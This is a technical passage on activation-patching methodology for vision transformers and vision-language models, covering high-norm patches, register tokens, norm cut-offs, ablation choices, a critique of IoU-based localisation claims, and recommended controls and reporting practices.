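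Evidence from a different method also suggests that the class token builds up over many layers. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) trained a simpler model to reproduce the MLP outputs of vision transformers from features in the same and earlier layers. Patch tokens depended mainly on features from their own layer, while the class token drew on features from many layers.

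In some models, the attention map is uninformative. *Beyond [cls]* (2024) found that in MAE the class token attends mostly to itself and spreads the rest of its attention almost evenly over the patches. If the spread were perfectly even, a four-patch mug would get 2% of the attention that goes to patches, whether or not it was relevant.

Similarity to the class token can be just as misleading. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) scored each patch by how strongly its features matched the class token in a classifier trained on ImageNet. Most of the highest-scoring patches were in the background. Masking more than half of the image, starting with the highest-scoring patches, didn't reduce accuracy and sometimes slightly improved it. Masking the lowest-scoring patches first sharply reduced accuracy. The background tokens had probably absorbed information about the object, so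 they resembled the class token even though the model didn't need the background pixels.

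## Handling register tokens and high-norm patches

Some background patches that resemble the class token also become high-norm patches, which store global information. These can be in different places in two images, so a researcher who copies activations between matching positions may accidentally copy or overwrite one.

### How they came to light

Darcet and colleagues found high-norm patches while investigating why LOST, a method that finds objects without using labels, worked well with features from DINO but poorly with features from its successor, DINOv2. DINOv2's attention maps also had bright spots in plain areas of background. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had an output norm (vector length) below 100, while a small, separate group had norms roughly ten times higher than the rest. A cut-off of 150 picked out 2.37% of tokens, which would be four or five in a 14 by 14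 grid.

The group emerged around layer 15 of 40, after about a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. Its members sat on patches that looked very similar to their neighbours. To see what the tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens:

| What the linear model predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
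| Exact position in the grid | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Pixels of the patch (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet category | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

A high-norm patch is nearly as good as the class token for telling cars apart, while a random ordinary patch is almost useless. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained models learn to recognise patches with redundant content and reuse their tokens to store and process global information.

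Darcet and colleagues found that training with register tokens removed the high-norm patches from the outputs of DINOv2, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DeiT-III (a classifier trained on labelled images). A single register was enough to remove the artifacts from DINOv2's attention maps. On one dataset, LOST's success rate rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 but fell slightly with OpenCLIP.

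### What held in other models

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) repeated the tests on a wider set of models, and the results supported the claim about global information. A linear model predicted the ImageNet category more accurately from high-norm patches than from ordinary ones, by 18 percentage points in the largest DINOv2 and by about 10 in the much smaller OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M. In all three models, high-norm patches also tended to resemble their neighbours. Registers again made DINOv2's attention maps cleaner without reducing its accuracy.

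The link between high-norm patches and model size did not hold, so a researcher can't tell from a model's size whether it has them. OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-S have high-norm patches, and those in OpenCLIP-B have longer vectors than those in the larger OpenCLIP-H. DINO and the two smaller DINOv2 models have none.

The loss of position information is also less general than it first seemed. In the largest DINOv2, the linear model found the exact position of 45.5% of ordinary patches and 7.6% of high-norm ones. In DeiT3-M the figures were 7.5% and 7.1%. In OpenCLIP-B, it found the exact position of high-norm patches slightly more often than that of ordinary ones (8.2% against 6.8%), although its average error on them was larger. Baxevanakis and colleagues write that the smaller models follow the same pattern as DINOv2, which is true for reconstructing pixels, but the position results are mixed.

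They also found bright spots in DINOv2-L's attention maps where the final feature map showed no unusual norms, and concluded that a token can attract a lot of attention without having a high norm. The mismatch may be partly because they measured norms at the last layer's output. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that the highest norms in DINOv2-L drop in that layer, which makes the outliers hard to distinguish, although they stand out clearly one layer earlier.

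Two hierarchical designs, Swin and PVT, behaved differently again. In PVT-b2, the linear model identified the exact position of every high-norm token but classified images less accurately from these tokens than from ordinary ones.

### The neurons that produce them

Jiang and colleagues traced the high norms to a few neurons in the MLPs. An MLP neuron computes one number for each token, called its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number to the token. High-norm patches appeared after the MLP of layer 6 in OpenCLIP-B and layer 17 in DINOv2-L. In each model, at most about two dozen neurons had very large activations at those patches.

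The method for finding these "register neurons" is simple:

1. Run the model on many images and flag every patch token whose norm exceeds a cut-off, such as 75 for OpenCLIP-B or 150 for DINOv2-L.
2. For each neuron in the layers leading up to the outliers, average its activation over the flagged positions.
3. Keep the neurons with the highest averages. Jiang and colleagues kept 10 in OpenCLIP-B and 45 in DINOv2-L.

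To move the high norm to a chosen patch, the researchers took each register neuron's highest activation anywhere in the image, wrote it in at the chosen position and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch then developed a high norm and drew the class token's attention, while the other patches no longer stood out. In OpenCLIP-B, random neurons didn't have this effect, even when given the same large activations. This is good evidence that the register neurons determine where high-norm patches appear.

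Moving the high norm onto a patch also removes that patch's own content. Jiang and colleagues showed this with photographs of objects that had a misleading word written over them. CLIP picked the word's label for 50.5% of the images. When they moved the high norms onto the patches containing the text, this fell to 7.5%, about the same as after painting over the text (7.6%).

Jiang and colleagues moved the high activations to an extra token, initialized to zeros, rather than to another patch. This "test-time register" requires no retraining. With it, DINOv2-L's ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3%, and LOST's success rate rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a model trained with registers. Setting the register neurons to zero without moving their activations elsewhere lowered OpenCLIP-B's ImageNet performance by about 20%. So the model needs the high-norm vectors, but their location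 doesn't seem to matter much.

### Why they cause trouble for position matching

Even a tiny shift can relocate the high-norm patches. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) cut two overlapping crops from the same image, one patch apart in each direction. The overlap contained exactly the same patches in both crops, yet CLIP's high-norm patches appeared in different places. To measure this, they calculated how far the class token's attention would have to move across the overlap to turn one crop's attention map into the other's:

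| Model | Attention to ordinary patches | Attention to high-norm patches |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.5 patches | 5.4 patches |
| CLIP-L/14 | 1.3 patches | 4.4 patches |
| CLIP-L/14 at 336 pixels | 1.5 patches | 5.2 patches |

The last of these is the encoder type and resolution that LLaVA-1.5 uses. Some of the gap is probably because attention spread over many ordinary patches changes smoothly, but in the example images the high-norm patches themselves appear in new positions.

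Moving a scene by a whole number of patches therefore keeps the mug's pixels aligned with the grid but may not keep the high-norm patches in the same part of the scene. Edits that don't move anything in the scene could also change where these patches appear, though Ro and colleagues didn't test that. Removing an object is a particular concern because high-norm patches tend to appear in areas like the plain background that replaces it.

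When a researcher copies a token from one run to the other, there are four possibilities:

| Source token | Recipient token | What the copy does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | replaces local content, as intended |
| High-norm | Ordinary | puts a vector with global information where the recipient expects local content |
| Ordinary | High-norm | erases one of the recipient's global stores |
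| High-norm | High-norm | exchanges global information |

This applies to object matching as well as index matching. If the mug is plain white, one of its patches could become high-norm, and that patch's vector would then contain little information about the mug.

Larger sets of patches are more likely to include a high-norm patch. If 2.37% of patches were high-norm and scattered at random, the chance of including at least one would be 9% for the mug's four patches, 32% with one ring of padding (16 patches) and 58% with two (36 patches). The real chance depends on the image and is probably higher when the padding covers bare table.

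It is hard to say how much each kind of accident matters. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that in CLIP-L and DINOv2-L, each high norm comes from a few extreme values within the vector, which are nearly the same for every image. Setting the two largest values in CLIP-L to zero reduced accuracy significantly, but setting them to their average hardly changed it. This suggests that erasing a high-norm vector is more damaging than replacing it with another. But the experiment changed only those two values, so it doesn't show that whole vectors are interchangeable.

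### Choosing a cut-off

One common rule flags tokens whose norms are more than two standard deviations above the mean. Another flags the 2% of tokens with the highest norms, even if none of the norms are unusually high. Baxevanakis and colleagues used the second rule on every model, including DINOv2-S, which has no high-norm patches. The tokens it flagged there were about as useful as the rest for predicting the image's category (57.0% accuracy versus 55.6%).

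The rule based on standard deviations has a similar weakness. If norms are normally distributed, it flags the roughly 2.3% of tokens that lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, even though none is unusual. A few extreme values can also raise the standard deviation so much that the rule misses smaller outliers. The table compares the two rules with a third, which flags any norm above three times the median. It assumes that every image has 196 patch tokens and the same pattern of norms, and that ordinary norms have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5.

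| Outliers in each image | Two standard deviations | Top 2% | Three times the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 or 5 flagged, all wrongly | about 4 flagged, all wrongly | none flagged |
| Five with norms of 500 | all 5 flagged | about 4 of the 5 flagged | all 5 flagged |
| One of 1,000 and one of 180 | only the larger flagged | both flagged, plus about 2 ordinary tokens | both flagged |

The factor of three is only an example. The cut-off should fall in a gap between two groups of norms, and a histogram shows whether that gap exists. If it doesn't, the model probably has no high-norm patches at that layer, and a cut-off chosen to select some anyway will only label ordinary tokens as special.

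A fixed norm cut-off works well when someone chooses it from a histogram of the model's patch norms, but it doesn't transfer between models. Ro and colleagues used 60 for CLIP-B/16 and 100 for the larger CLIP models, while Darcet and colleagues used 150 for DINOv2.

### Handling them step by step

Before replacing activations in a model without registers, a researcher can do the following:

1. Run the model on both images and record the norm of every patch token after each layer.
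2. Find the first layer with a separate group of high norms. Replacements before that layer can't copy or overwrite a high-norm patch directly, although they may change where one appears later.
3. Set a cut-off for each later layer and list the flagged positions in both runs. If the norms drop in the last layer, use the list from the layer before.
4. Check whether any flagged position from either run falls inside the set to replace. With object matching, check the source positions in the source run and the destinations in the recipient run.
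5. If any do, exclude them, replace the high-norm patches as a separate group, or move the high norms to an added token in both runs.

Excluding high-norm patches is easiest. If one of the mug's four patches is high-norm in either run, the researcher copies only the other three. This may leave out part of the object, so it makes sense to run a control that excludes the same number of ordinary object patches instead.

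Replacing the high-norm patches as a group shows whether they affect the answer. Suppose they occupy slots 20 and 150 in the source run and slots 33 and 150 in the recipient run. Copying slots 20, 33 and 150 from the source to the same slots in the recipient removes the recipient's high-norm patch at slot 33, adds the source's at slot 20 and replaces the recipient's with the source's at slot 150. The recipient still has two high-norm patches, but both come from the source image. The copy also transfers a little local content at slots 20 and 33, so replacing a group of ordinary background patches is a useful comparison.

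The third option is to add a test-time register in both runs, which moves the high norms into an extra token at a fixed index. The researcher can copy that token or leave it alone, and the patch tokens no longer contain outliers. The drawback is that the experiment now studies an edited model. Its accuracy may be unchanged, but the researcher should check that it still gives the same answers as the original model on the image pairs being studied, and ideally repeat the main result in the original.

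None of this is necessary for models trained with registers if their patch norms show no outliers. Each register has the same slot for every image, so registers can be matched by number. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, Sun and colleagues found the extreme values only in register 3, for every image they used. A slot's role can differ between models, so a finding about register 3 in one model may not hold for register 3 in another.

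### Zeroing registers and substituting them

Knowing how to match registers doesn't settle whether they need replacing. One way to find out is to set them to zero and see what breaks, but this can be very misleading. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, compared zeroing with three substitutes:

- the average value of each register at that layer, from 5,000 images
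- random noise with the same mean and variance
- the registers of other images, reshuffled separately at each layer

They replaced all four registers throughout the network, not just at one layer. They then tested how well simple classifiers could identify the image's category from the class token and label the regions of an image from its patch tokens. These are the results for the small models:

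| Registers | DINOv2, category | DINOv3, category | DINOv2, regions | DINOv3, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.3% | 62.0% | 71.3% | 78.5% |
| Zero | 48.4% | 25.4% | 61.7% | 47.6% |
| Average | 67.0% | 62.1% | 71.6% | 78.6% |
| Noise | 67.0% | 62.0% | 71.5% | 78.6% |
| Other images | 67.8% | 62.0% | 71.2% | 78.6% |

Zeroing the registers lowered performance by up to 36.6 percentage points, while every substitute stayed within about one point of the original. Results were similar for the next larger model. The register slots evidently have to contain something plausible, but for these tasks it doesn't have to carry information about the particular image.

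Two controls make this more convincing. Zeroing four random patch tokens lowered performance by at most about two points, so the registers are unusually sensitive to zeroing. Replacing the class token with its average value reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the same as guessing, so a substitute does cause damage when a token's content matters.

Zeroing can also exaggerate how much the registers depend on each other. In *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers*, Parodi and Segado (2026) zeroed the registers one at a time. In DINOv3, the four losses added up to 7.0 points, while zeroing all four together caused a loss of 36.6. They interpret this as evidence that registers work as a coordinated system. But if zeroing does harm mainly by introducing vectors that never normally occur in the model, the gap may only mean that the harm grows faster than the number of abnormal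 tokens. Repeating the comparison with registers from other images instead of zeros would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Does model size explain the disagreement?

These results seem to conflict with those of Lappe and Giese, who found that registers dominate the class token's last attention step in large DINOv2 models. Model size probably explains the difference. Parodi and colleagues tested only the two smaller sizes, and at those sizes Lappe and Giese also found that patches supply most of the output.

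But Sun and colleagues had already tried a similar substitution at all four sizes. They fixed every register at its average value after every layer, using averages from 10,000 images, and measured ImageNet accuracy:

| DINOv2 with registers | Original | Registers fixed at their averages |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Base | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| Large | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| Giant | 87.0% | 87.0% |

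So size alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Even the largest model classifies images just as well when its registers contain nothing about them.

More likely, the experiments measured different things. Lappe and Giese cut the last layer's attention to the registers and put nothing in its place. Suppose a register supplies the same vector v for every image, and the class token gives it 80% of its attention for one image and 30% for another. The register contributes 0.8v to the first output and 0.3v to the second. Cutting the attention removes this difference, but fixing the register at its average preserves it. With several attention heads and four registers, differences in attention could make up a large part of the output even if the registers never changed.

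Lappe and Giese's comparison also left out the class token's previous state, which is part of the output that Sun and colleagues used for classification. If the class token already contains the image's category before the last layer, a large change in that layer's attention output might not affect the prediction.

Fixing the registers at every layer also shows only that the model can do without their usual content. The model might use that content in an ordinary run and rely on other tokens when it is missing. A good test, which neither study ran, would be to give the giant model another image's registers just before the last layer, then measure both its accuracy and the similarity score that Lappe and Giese used.

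Registers contain information about the image. Jiang and colleagues predicted the ImageNet category from one of DINOv2-L's trained registers with 83.1% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for the class token. Yellapragada, Thopalli and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation*, argue that registers add useful information beyond the class token's. However, Baxevanakis and colleagues found that adding registers to a classifier's input of class and patch tokens changed its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by less than 0.2 points.

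For a question about an image's category, leaving the registers at the recipient run's values is therefore a reasonable default. None of these studies tested whether that also holds for spatial questions, such as whether a mug is to the left of a plate. The researcher can check by copying only the registers from the source run. If this changes the answer, the main experiment should include copying the registers as a separate condition.

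### Register tests in vision-language models

In vision-language models, researchers have usually tested high-norm tokens at the language model's input and found that removing them has almost no effect. Neo and colleagues flagged image tokens with the two-standard-deviation rule, which selected an average of 3.1 out of 576 in LLaVA-1.5. A normal distribution would have given about 13, so the norms probably included some real outliers. Mean replacement of the flagged tokens removed the object from 5.1% of descriptions and changed none of the correct yes/no answers. For LLaVA-Phi, the figures were 7.6% and 0%. Replacing five random tokens removed the object from 0% of descriptions in LLaVA-1.5 and 3.7% in LLaVA-Phi, so the flagged tokens mattered slightly more than random ones but far less than the object's own tokens.

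Schaumlöffel and colleagues used the same rule and found even smaller effects. Localisation fell by at most half a point in the two LLaVA models and not at all in InternVL-3.5. Object naming changed by −0.4 to +1.4 points.

This is fairly strong evidence that these language models don't rely on high-norm image tokens to identify or locate objects. It doesn't show whether the vision encoder relies on high-norm patches, because the researcher removes the tokens after the encoder has finished. If the mug's patch tokens picked up information from a high-norm patch at layer 15, they still contain it after that patch's image token is removed.

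Flagging the image tokens with the largest norms after the projector might pick the wrong ones, because the projector can lengthen some vectors and shorten others, so these tokens may not come from the encoder's high-norm patches. It would be safer to flag patches inside the encoder and then follow their positions through the projector.

Jiang and colleagues came closer to separating the two roles. They added a test-time register to the vision encoder of a LLaVA model based on Llama 3, moved the high norms into it, and withheld it from the language model, so only the encoder could use it. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. Together with the loss in OpenCLIP when no token held the high-norm activations, this suggests that encoders need these vectors but language models don't.

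To test this in a single model, a researcher could replace the high-norm patches inside the encoder, from the layer where they first appear up to the projector, while the model recomputes all the other tokens. Replacing them with average values would show whether the encoder depends on their information about the particular image, and replacing them with high-norm vectors from another image would show whether the wrong information causes errors. If either replacement changes the answer but the same replacement at the language model's input does not, the information must have reached the answer through other patch tokens.

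## Checking a claim about where information sits

High-norm patches might also explain a surprising result about CLIP. Kumar S and colleagues restored single tokens in its vision encoder and found that the most influential ones often lay outside the object named in the text. If that holds generally, the patches covering an object are a poor place to start replacing activations. The conclusion may be right, but their measurements are weaker evidence for it than they appear.

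### What the study measured

The corrupted image had Gaussian noise all over it. The output was CLIP's similarity score between the image and a text such as "the lady with the blue shirt". Kumar S and colleagues restored one token at one layer, computed the recovery score, and compared it with the overlap between the token's patch and a box around the target. They measured overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area the patch and the box share divided by the total area they cover.

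Across 100 samples, the correlation between recovery and IoU was only 0.062. In one example, a single token recovered 0.718 of the gap at an IoU of 0.049. They then repeated the test in six larger vision-language models with two other corruptions, blur and DDPM noise (the kind used to train diffusion image generators):

| Corruption | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM noise | 0.001 (SmolVLM) | 0.091 (Qwen-2.5) |
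| Blur | −0.022 (LLaVA-NeXT) | 0.052 (DeepSeek-VL) |

The SmolVLM figures come from a single run, while the other models had six to ten runs per corruption.

### Why the overlap is nearly always low

A patch is usually much smaller than the box. If it lies wholly inside a box with the area of n patches, the shared area is one patch and the combined area is n patches, so the IoU is 1/n. If the box has the area of 100 patches, no patch can have an IoU above 0.01, even one in the middle of the object.

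The 0.049 in the example could therefore come from a patch entirely inside a box of about 20 patches, or from a patch with 23% of its area inside a box of four patches. Kumar S and colleagues also mention other influential tokens with zero overlap, which were outside the box, but they don't report how many.

Pooling images makes this worse because IoU then depends on the size of the object. Suppose two images have 196 patches each, and the object covers exactly 4 patches in the first and 100 in the second. Every object patch recovers 0.1 and every other patch recovers nothing. The information is perfectly localised, yet the correlation between recovery and IoU is only 0.34, because each object patch has an IoU of 0.25 in the first image and 0.01 in the second.

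A better measure is coverage, the share of the patch that lies inside the object. Coverage is 1 for any patch wholly inside the object and 0 for any patch wholly outside it, whatever the object's size. In the two-image example, the correlation rises to 1. If an outline of the object is available, it's better to use that than a box, because the corners of a box often contain background.

Even with coverage, a low correlation is weak evidence against localisation. Suppose an object covers 100 of 196 patches, and one patch inside it produces the entire effect. The correlation between recovery and coverage is then 0.07, about the same as the reported 0.062. The correlation is high only if most of the object's patches matter, which is a much stronger condition than localisation.

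It makes more sense to calculate how much of the total recovery falls inside the object:

share inside = Σ cₜ × max(Γₜ, 0) / Σ max(Γₜ, 0)

Here, cₜ is the coverage of token t and Γₜ is its recovery score. The researcher would compute the object's share of the recovery for each image and layer, then compare it with the object's share of the grid. An object that covers 10% of the grid and accounts for 40% of the recovery has four times its proportional share. The researcher would need to count negative scores separately because the formula leaves them out.

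Some of the study's own figures suggest localisation, including the average number of tokens that are apparently in both the top k by recovery and the top k by overlap. The paper doesn't define k, but the figures roughly fit k = 10. If the rankings cover LLaVA-1.5's 576 patches, two unrelated top tens would share 10 × 10/576 = 0.17 tokens on average. The reported averages are more than ten times higher, at 2.0 for DDPM noise and 1.8 for blur. Part of the excess could come from a general bias towards central patches, since photographs often have their subject near the centre. For InternVL, the average is below 0.1, which is about what chance would give with 1,024 patches.

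### Special tokens and groups

It would be odd for one ordinary patch to recover 72% of the score when noise covers the whole image. The restored token more likely holds global information, but Kumar S and colleagues don't treat the class token or high-norm patches separately. CLIP computes its image embedding from the class token, so restoring that token late in the encoder has to recover nearly all of the score.

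If a few high-norm patches in the background produce most of the large scores outside the box, the result provides little evidence about ordinary patches. The researcher could flag the high-norm patches and check whether the influential ordinary patches still lie mostly outside the object.

The study also didn't restore groups of tokens. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that ranking components one at a time can miss mechanisms that only combinations reveal. If CLIP needs any two of a mug's four patches, restoring one patch alone has no effect, and a background patch with a small effect ranks above all four. Kumar S and colleagues suggest that the models rely on information distributed beyond the object, but redundancy within the object could produce the same low correlation. Restoring all the object's tokens together would help distinguish these explanations.

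### Why studies find both localised and spread information

Studies that seem to disagree about where information sits often differ in several ways at once. In *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, for example, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the language models of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat on 500 COCO photographs. They asked whether a certain object was present and added noise to the entire image. They then restored a whole group of tokens at one layer and measured the probability of "yes".

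Their three image groups were the object's tokens, the "early" tokens before the object in the sequence, which served as a control, and the "late" tokens after it. They also used four groups of text tokens, including the word for the object and the last token of the prompt. For MLP outputs, they describe a progression from the object's image tokens in early layers to its word in middle layers and the last token in deep layers.

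The early tokens are an imperfect control. In the earlier LLaVA-1.5 example, the mug covers rows 8 to 12 and columns 7 to 11 of a 24 by 24 grid. The groups therefore differ greatly in size, with 199 early tokens, 25 object tokens and 276 late ones. The other 76 are background tokens between the first and last object tokens in the sequence, and they belong to no group. Also, because the questions were about objects that were present, a replacement that merely made the model more inclined to answer "yes" would count as recovery. Asking about absent objects would reveal this bias.

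The table compares this study with others:

| Study | What the model had to determine | Intervention | Tokens changed together | Where the information seemed to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neo and colleagues | which object is present | mean replacement at the language model's input | object, with up to two rings | in and around the object |
| Schaumlöffel and colleagues | an object's name or bounding box | mean replacement at the language model's input | object, with up to two rings | in the object |
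| Li and colleagues | whether an object is present | restoring after noise, in the language model | one group | in the object early, in the last token late |
| Cui and colleagues | which object is beside another | swapping between clean images | objects, with or without strips | in the objects and background |
| Izadi and colleagues | the image's category | copying into a blank run, in the encoder | usually nine patches | mostly in the object |
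| Kumar S and colleagues | whether image and text match | restoring after noise, in the encoder | one token | often outside the object |

Some of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Background tokens can help show where an object is without containing anything about what it is, so finding identity in the object's tokens is consistent with finding order in a wider strip of tokens.

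The result also depends on the image in the recipient run. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* tested two kinds of image in Qwen3-VL-4B. When the recipient run had a clean image of a different object, replacing the text tokens at every layer almost never changed which object the model named. When the image was pure noise, the same kind of replacement produced the right name for all the drawn shapes and 82% of the photographs. The text tokens contained the object's identity in both cases, but they determined the answer only when the recipient run had no clear image of another object.

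In any study that restores activations into a noisy run, including those by Li and colleagues and Kumar S and colleagues, a high recovery score may identify tokens that the model can use when the rest of the image is unreadable, while an ordinary run may depend on other tokens. Removing tokens has a related weakness, because the model can switch to a backup and perform just as well.

The choice of score can also change the conclusion. In the noise experiment, when the model had to choose among four directions, the text tokens gave the correct location of a drawn shape in every case. But the recovery score was only 0.08, because without that restriction the model preferred words such as "center".

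Depth explains other differences, because tokens exchange information as they pass through the encoder. Lepori and colleagues, for example, could transfer an object's colour or shape through its own tokens only in early layers. But information can stay localised despite this mixing. The mean replacements in LLaVA took place after the encoder, and the object's own tokens still mattered far more than random ones.

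A study can locate information only as precisely as the sets of tokens it compares. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* concludes that visual information is spread across many image tokens, because replacing the last text token did almost nothing while replacing all the image tokens changed most answers. This rules out the last text token at the chosen layer, but it doesn't show that the information is spread across the image, because the experiment never replaced the banana's tokens alone. By contrast, *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced nouns and adjectives in captions back to small sets of image regions, though it illustrates this with individual examples.

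### Controls and the errors they expose

Seven controls cover most of the ways in which a claim about location can go wrong:

| Control | Error it exposes |
|---|---|
| Replace a run's activations with its own | the code changes the output when it shouldn't |
| Replace an equal number of random tokens | the effect depends only on how many tokens change |
| Replace the same shape elsewhere in the image | any connected region would have the same effect |
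| Replace the complement | other tokens contain the same evidence |
| Copy from an irrelevant source object | any foreign activations would change the answer |
| Test both restoring and disrupting | redundancy looks like irrelevance |
| Test the chosen set on held-out images | the set won the search by chance |

Replacing activations with their own values should leave the output unchanged, apart from rounding. This test doesn't catch a wrong row or column, because every slot gets its own vector back. To check the positions, the researcher can draw a bright square in one patch of a blank image and confirm that only the expected slot changes before the first attention step.

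Replacing random tokens shows how much damage to expect from the number of replacements alone. In tests by Neo and colleagues on LLaVA-1.5, replacing 40 random tokens removed the object from 2% of descriptions. Replacing 40 tokens chosen by a gradient method removed it from 49%, and replacing the object's tokens plus one ring of tokens around them, about 33 in total, removed it from 72%.

Random tokens are scattered, but an object is a connected region, so moving its footprint elsewhere gives a closer comparison. On the 14 by 14 grid, the mug's 2 by 2 footprint has 169 possible placements, of which 151 avoid both the mug and the plate. If the mug's effect is larger than all 151, it ranks first of 152. This would happen by chance about 0.7% of the time if every placement were equally likely to rank first. They aren't quite equally likely, because central patches may matter more in general,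 so comparing placements at a similar distance from the centre is also useful.

Testing the complement can show that a model uses evidence outside the object even when the object clearly matters. Neo and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to certain image tokens at every layer of LLaVA-1.5. Blocking the object's tokens and one ring of tokens around them reduced performance to 67% of its original level, and blocking all the other image tokens reduced it to 82%. The model evidently used both, although the object contributed more relative to its size.

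Copying tokens from an irrelevant object tests whether their content matters. For the question about the mug and the plate, the researcher could replace the mug's tokens with a shoe's. It's best to take the shoe from an image with the same correct answer as the recipient, because Huang and Chang found that an object's token can transfer the answer for its whole source image. If the answer still changes, the copy has probably disrupted the computation. Parodi and colleagues used the same principle when they gave a model the registers of other images and found that performance hardly changed.

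*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses the same scale to test both directions. In the recovery score, it replaces the corrupted value with the recipient run's value and the clean value with the source run's value, so a score of 1 always means that the output reached the source run's value. If disrupting the mug lowers the lead of "left" from 4.0 to 1.0, and the corrupted run (the source here) has a lead of −2.0, the score is (1.0 − 4.0)/(−2.0 − 4.0) = 0.5.

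### Searching thousands of cells

A search over 196 patches and 12 layers produces 2,352 scores, and the highest is likely to be partly luck. Suppose no token has any real effect, but each score varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 per image. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest one in a single image will typically be about 0.7. Averaging each score over 100 images before picking the highest reduces it to about 0.07. Real scores are correlated between neighbouring cells, which reduces the problem somewhat, but a high score for the best token in one example, such as 0.718, is still weak evidence by itself.

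Significance tests have the same problem. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 118 of the 2,352 cells would appear significant even if none had an effect. Cui and colleagues corrected for this when they checked whether using 100 image pairs instead of 50 changed their results. Of 119 tests, five were significant before the correction, about as many as expected by chance, and none were significant after it.

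The simplest remedy is to split the images before the search. The researcher uses one half to choose the layer, the tokens and any cut-off, then measures the effect once on the other half. All edited versions of a photograph should go in the same half. The researcher should report the final result with a confidence interval calculated over images, because 100 images provide at most 100 independent examples, even if they yield thousands of token scores.

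### What to report

Missing details can make a result impossible to interpret. Kumar S and colleagues don't name the CLIP variant they used, and patch size can differ between variants. In a 224-pixel image, an object the size of 20 patches covers 41% of the image if patches are 32 pixels wide, but only 8% if they are 14 pixels wide. They also don't explain which output replaced the similarity score in models that generate text. Cui and colleagues set a better example by listing the grid size, pixels per token, tokens per object, object spacing and strip width for every model.

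To let others repeat an experiment, a report should state:

- the exact model version, image preprocessing, patch size and token grid
- how the researchers made the image pairs, which pairs they excluded, and the type, strength and random seed of any noise
- which run supplied the activations, which run received them, and the exact layer and component
- how positions correspond, the overlap rule, any padding, and the number of tokens replaced
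- what happened to the class token, registers and high-norm patches, including the norm cut-off
- the prompt, the output measure, its clean and corrupted values, and any clipping of scores
- how many layers and token sets the search covered, and which images served for choosing and for testing
- the result of every control, with the number of images and a confidence interval
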